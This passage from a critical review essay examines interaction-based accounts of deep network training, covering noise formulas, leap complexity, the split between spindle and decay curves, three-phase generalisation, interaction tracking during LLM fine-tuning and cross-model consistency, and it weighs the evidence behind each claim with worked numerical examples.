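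The comparison also leaves out the size of the scores, which the formula predicts at each noise level along with how the strength divides among orders. In the first example, the predicted score with both parts present is about 1.9 at σ² = 0.25, against 3 in the finished network. Ren and colleagues normalise both distributions, which removes this information. They could have tested the σ² fitted to the distribution's shape against the absolute strength at the same epoch, without fitting anything new.

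### A sequence without dates

The theory predicts the order of events but not their timing, so the same sequence of distributions could take ten epochs or a thousand. Ren and colleagues say they don't know how σ² depends on the progress of training, but suspect that it doesn't fall linearly with the number of epochs. The learning rate, the size of the training set and the architecture affect the formula only through the finished network that it takes as input. Ren and colleagues note that architecture affects both the length of the phases and the final state, and leave this to future work.

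A developer can't use the theory during training to forecast when complex interactions will appear, because the calculation needs w*, which exists only after training ends. Ren and colleagues' proposal for early stopping relies on measuring interactions during training, so its success doesn't depend on the formula.

The formula also does not describe overfitting. It contains no test data, and it applies equally to useful and memorised complex interactions if both are in w*.

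Other theorists have tried to derive the timing from gradient descent itself. In *SGD learning on neural networks: leap complexity and saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2023), Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz considered targets that depend on only a few of d inputs, where each input is randomly +1 or −1, or Gaussian. In the ±1 case, any such target is a sum of products of inputs. Its leap is the largest number of new inputs that the network must pick up at once when it learns the products in the most favourable order.

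The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one new input to those before it. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. Abbe and co-authors conjectured that training time grows roughly as the number of inputs, d, raised to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is below 2. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the first target would take about 10,000 steps and the second about a million. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on a class of targets with Gaussian data.

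This setting is much narrower than that of the nine networks in the NeurIPS paper, but the prediction is stronger. It is derived from the target and the training method, and it could turn out to be wrong, because no one adjusts a noise level afterwards to make the timing fit.

The two theories also differ on what makes an interaction hard to learn. In the NeurIPS formula, the penalty on an interaction depends only on its order. Under leap complexity, the two targets above have very different training times despite having the same highest order, because learning simpler products can help the network learn complex ones. An AND of several ±1 inputs, written out as products, contains every smaller product of those inputs, so its leap is 1 however many inputs it has. With many inputs, though, each product has a small coefficient, which can still slow learning. On this view, the "wrong" low-order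 effects in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may be real parts of the target that the network learned first.

Even theories of this kind predict timing only for the training method they analyse. The leap results assume that the network sees fresh data at every step. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Yatin Dandi and co-authors, 2024) showed that a two-layer network trained repeatedly on the same batch can start to learn some high-leap targets within two steps. The networks in the Zhang lab's experiments also reused their data.

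## Do later studies tie complex interactions to overfitting, and does the pattern hold in language models?

The noise formula can't separate useful interactions from overfitted ones. The lab tried twice to do so in 2025, and in 2026 it applied similar methods to language models. Quanshi Zhang co-authored all these studies.

### Splitting the distribution in two

In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that interactions that generalise are strongest at the lowest orders and weaken as order rises (a decay-shaped distribution), while those that don't generalise are concentrated in the middle orders (a spindle-shaped distribution).

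Their first evidence came from ordinary training. They compared each network's distribution at the end of the first phase with its later distribution and found a spindle-shaped difference. But they had divided all strengths by the total strength at order one, so that total is 1 at both times. Order one can then change only by shifting between positive and negative effects, which pushes the low end of the curve towards zero regardless of what the network learned.

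They also disturbed trained image classifiers, in one test by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters and in another by making small adversarial changes to the input. The formula they print for the adversarial changes would raise the score of the correct answer, so it probably contains a sign error. In both tests, the changes in the interactions formed a spindle, which grew with the size of the disturbance.

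These tests show how noise affects interactions. Cheng and colleagues connect noise with overfitting by arguing that a pattern learned for a few samples acts like noise on all the others. That is plausible, but neither test involves memorised samples or checks an interaction on new data. A spindle is also easy to produce, because any disturbance that changes all effects by similar amounts will create one, as in the untrained network.

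Cheng and colleagues then fitted a network's whole distribution as the sum of two curves. For order k, these are:

- spindle: b · C(αn, k)
- decay: d · A(k, σ²)

C(αn, k) is the binomial coefficient from the model of the untrained network, with αn in place of n and extended to fractional values. The factor α accounts for the fact that not all parts interact in a trained network. With ten parts and α = 0.6, the spindle is proportional to 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 at orders one to six, so it peaks at order three. A(k, σ²) is the strength at order k after Ren and colleagues' noise formula has shrunk the converged interactions. The fitted values of α, b, d and σ² minimise the squared error over the positive and negative totals at every order.

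When the researchers added more noise, the fitted spindle grew and the decay curve changed little, as they had predicted. During ordinary training, the spindle shrank in the first phase and returned in the second.

However, neither curve has to keep the shape it is named after. With ten parts and α below 0.3, the "spindle" is highest at order one. At zero noise, the "decay" curve is the finished network's distribution, whatever its shape. Setting σ² = 0, d = 1 and b = 0 therefore fits the finished network perfectly and attributes none of its interactions to overfitting. The split depends on how far the researchers keep σ² from zero. Their stated limit, σ² ≤ 0.001, allows zero, but they may have meant ≥, since they describe the noise level as "large".

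Even a reliable split between the decay-shaped and spindle-shaped parts would apply only to totals, not to individual interactions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that every interaction in the decay-shaped part generalises, or that every interaction in the spindle-shaped part doesn't generalise.

### Checking interactions against a second network

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, proposed a test of whether an individual interaction generalises. They trained a second, baseline network on the test set and counted an interaction as generalisable if it was salient in both networks and changed the score in the same direction in both. The paper is an earlier, fuller version of the *Technical Report* mentioned above and is visibly a draft, with question marks in place of appendix numbers.

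Zhou et al.'s similarity measure compared average effects over training and test samples, whereas the new test gives a yes or no for each interaction on each sample. He et al. wanted such a test because they thought two of the lab's earlier arguments, from wrong labels and from sensitivity to noise, were not rigorous enough.

They list nine networks: five image classifiers and four language models trained or fine-tuned on film reviews. (Two of the language models have more than a billion parameters, yet the conclusion states that the researchers had not evaluated any that large.) In most cases higher-order interactions were less generalisable, and training went through three phases:

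1. The network loses most of its initial noise and learns simple interactions, many of which generalise.
2. It learns increasingly complex interactions, which generalise less and less well. Test loss still falls, but more slowly.
3. It learns mainly complex interactions that don't generalise. Test loss levels off or rises while training loss keeps falling.

The second and third phases together correspond to the second phase of the earlier account.

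He and colleagues go further and call non-generalisable interactions a direct cause of the gap between training and test loss. They subtracted the effects of these interactions from each score and recomputed both losses. The gap shrank considerably, mainly because training loss rose while test loss barely changed.

The choice of baseline makes this result hard to interpret. The baseline network had learned the right answers to the test samples but had not been trained on the original network's training samples. On a test sample, the interactions the two networks share will tend to support the right answer, so keeping only those does little harm. The baseline has no such advantage on a training sample, so part of the gap could close regardless of what caused it. Also, when training loss is close to zero, removing almost any set of helpful effects will raise it.

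The experiment would be stronger with two controls, a baseline trained on a third set of data and a test that removes randomly chosen interactions of the same order and total strength. Without them, it shows that the gap can be located in certain interactions, but not that they cause it. Some interactions must account for the gap, because the score is by definition a sum of interactions.

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a fairer design, splitting the Tiny ImageNet training set into two equal halves and training a VGG-16 classifier on each. Interactions shared by the two networks made up more than 70% of the strength at order one but about 33% at order six. Across all orders, the networks shared 42.7% of positive strength and 31.6% of negative strength. After eight epochs, most of the strength was at orders one and two, where sharing was already high.

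Simple interactions have an advantage in this comparison because there are few of them. If the second network had salient effects for eight of the ten single parts and ten of the 252 sets of five, all chosen at random and with random signs, a first-order interaction would match by chance 40% of the time and a fifth-order one about 2% of the time. Training two networks on the same half of the data, from different random starting values, would show how much of the disagreement arises even when the data doesn't change.

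The August paper doesn't repeat the removal test. It claims a "strong association" between complex interactions and overfitting, which is as much as the evidence supports.

### What happens when a language model is fine-tuned?

A pretrained model doesn't start from random parameters, so its first phase can look different. Cheng and colleagues found this with BERT-Medium, which started with mostly low-order interactions instead of a spindle-shaped distribution. They suggest that the model had already learned these interactions in pretraining.

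*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (May 2026) tracks interactions during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model further on example prompts and desired answers. Some earlier researchers found that SFT makes models better at following instructions, while others found that it causes overfitting or makes models forget what they knew. The lab studied seven combinations of model and data.

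| Data | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|
| GoEmotions: about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
| Unilaw-R1-Data: legal questions | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k: over 15,000 instructions with human-written responses | Gemma-3-4B |

The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to its layers. Each run made 30 passes through the data, with 64 examples per step. They analysed the score of the first token (word or word fragment) of the desired response and treated a sample of words from each prompt as the input parts.

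Let Ω₀ be the set of salient interactions before fine-tuning and Ω_t the set after t steps. The researchers sorted interactions into three groups:

- Removed: in Ω₀ but not in Ω_t.
- Preserved: in Ω₀ and in every later set up to Ω_t.
- Newly emerged: in Ω_t but not preserved.

They judged the quality of each group by two ratios:

- shared ratio = Σ|I(S)| over the interactions that another model shares, divided by Σ|I(S)| over the whole group
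- uncancelled ratio = |Σ I(S)| / Σ|I(S)|, both over the whole group

If a group has effects of 3, 1 and −2, and another model shares only the first, the shared ratio is 3/6, or 50%, and the uncancelled ratio is 2/6, or 33%. A low uncancelled ratio means the group has little net effect on the score, which the researchers treat as a sign of noise.

Most of the removal happened within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, and both their ratios were close to zero. The few interactions that emerged during this stage were relatively good on both measures. Later, many high-order interactions emerged. They largely cancelled each other out, and the other model mostly lacked them. The researchers report that the growth of these interactions closely tracked a widening loss gap.

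The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their strength was shared with the other model. The set of preserved interactions settled within about 1,000 steps, after which those interactions mainly grew stronger. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly removes noise and strengthens interactions the model already had, and teaches it few reliable new ones.

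The shared ratio is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds. The comparison model had a different architecture but was fine-tuned on the same dataset, so two models that memorise the same quirk of the data will make it look generalisable. (The Gemma run had no comparison model, so the researchers report only the uncancelled ratio for it.)

Fine-tuning the comparison model also biases the ratio for removed interactions. Suppose both models shared a useful interaction and fine-tuning removed it from both. The researchers would find it in the first model before fine-tuning but not in the fine-tuned comparison model, so they would count it as unshared. Comparing the removed interactions with those in the comparison model before its fine-tuning would better test whether they were noise.

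The definition of the preserved group favours stable interactions. An interaction that dips below the salience threshold once and then returns counts as newly emerged, even though the model had it from the start. High-order interactions are more sensitive to small disturbances, so they are more likely to be counted as new in this way. The definition therefore explains some of the contrast between the simple, reliable preserved group and the complex, noisy emerging group.

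The researchers also predicted the target token from each group alone. Preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than removed or late-emerging ones, which the researchers present as evidence that the preserved group is the "backbone" of the model's inference. But this test largely repeats the cancellation measure, because the loss depends on the sum of a group's effects. If the effects sum to zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is about 0.69, compared with 95% and about 0.05 if they sum to 3.

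A thousand steps of 64 examples is 64,000 examples, more than one full pass through GoEmotions and over four through Dolly, which hardly supports the paper's statement that "a small number of training samples" is enough. The stage looks brief partly because the runs were so long. Thirty passes through GoEmotions take about 27,000 steps, and the learning rate rose for the first tenth of them. A different schedule could easily move the boundary.

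### Do different language models share interactions?

If interactions shared between models are the reliable ones, it matters how much models generally share. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 open models, including several generations of Qwen and Llama. They used financial texts and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and treated ten words from each prompt as the input parts.

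For a typical prediction, a pair of models shared between 2 and 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 were not shared. The shared ones were usually simpler, individually stronger and more consistent in direction. To measure how much they matter, Lou and colleagues added up the shared effects and the unshared effects separately and calculated

κ = |shared sum| / (|shared sum| + |unshared sum|).

Among the newer models, κ was between 61% and 77%, including for pairs from different families. It was lower for older models such as BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and Falcon-7B.

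These percentages describe net effects, so κ can be high even when two models have mostly different interactions. For example, suppose two models share two interactions with effects of 2 and 1, and the first also has 60 unshared ones, 31 with an effect of 0.5 and 29 with an effect of −0.5. The shared effects sum to 3 and the unshared effects sum to 1, so κ is 75%, but the shared interactions account for only 3 of the 33 units of total strength, or 9%.

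The choice of target token also favours agreement between the models. For each prompt, Lou and colleagues picked the token with the best combined ranking from the two models, so they mostly studied predictions that were likely under both. This makes the comparison fair, but the results show little about cases where the models disagree.

Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on common patterns of inference. But the models aren't fully independent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, one of the newer ones, is built on a Llama model, and different developers train on much of the same public text. Also, BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so their lower scores may reflect the training task as much as their age or ability.

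In a smaller check across model families, Zhang and colleagues' August paper compares Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Sharing was again highest at orders one and two. Interactions of orders eight to ten were too rare for the researchers to draw firm conclusions.

Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that language models of up to about 14 billion parameters respond to some of the same simple word combinations. The studies don't show that those combinations lead to correct answers, since models trained on similar text can share mistakes. Lou and colleagues note that they studied single tokens, not long answers or multi-step reasoning, and left out larger and closed models.

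### Stopping early and using less data

The fine-tuning study suggests that developers could monitor interactions and stop fine-tuning when the removal stage ends, and that they could save money by collecting less fine-tuning data. He and colleagues likewise suggest using the loss of generalisation power as a signal to stop.

Neither study tests such a rule. To test it, researchers would stop some training runs at the point the interactions indicate and others when loss on held-out data stops improving, then compare the resulting models on new tasks. Measuring held-out loss is also much faster. The fine-tuning study reports that extracting interactions takes 30 to 50 seconds per sample, so checking 50 samples at one checkpoint would take 25 to 42 minutes. To justify the extra time, interactions would have to provide information that held-out loss doesn't, such as which samples a model is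 overfitting.

The advice to collect less data is also untested. The researchers varied training time, not the amount of data, and more diverse data might delay the overfitting they observed. They cite a commercial diagnostic platform, SymTrustAI, as an example of industrial use, but give no results from it on early stopping.

Stopping at the first rise in complex interactions could also end training too early if a network generalises late. Physicists Robert de Mello Koch and Animik Ghosh proposed a different two-phase account in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics* (2025), with rapid curve-fitting followed by slower compression. They point to cases such as grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly long before it does well on new data. They don't measure the lab's interactions, so their account doesn't contradict the lab's curves.
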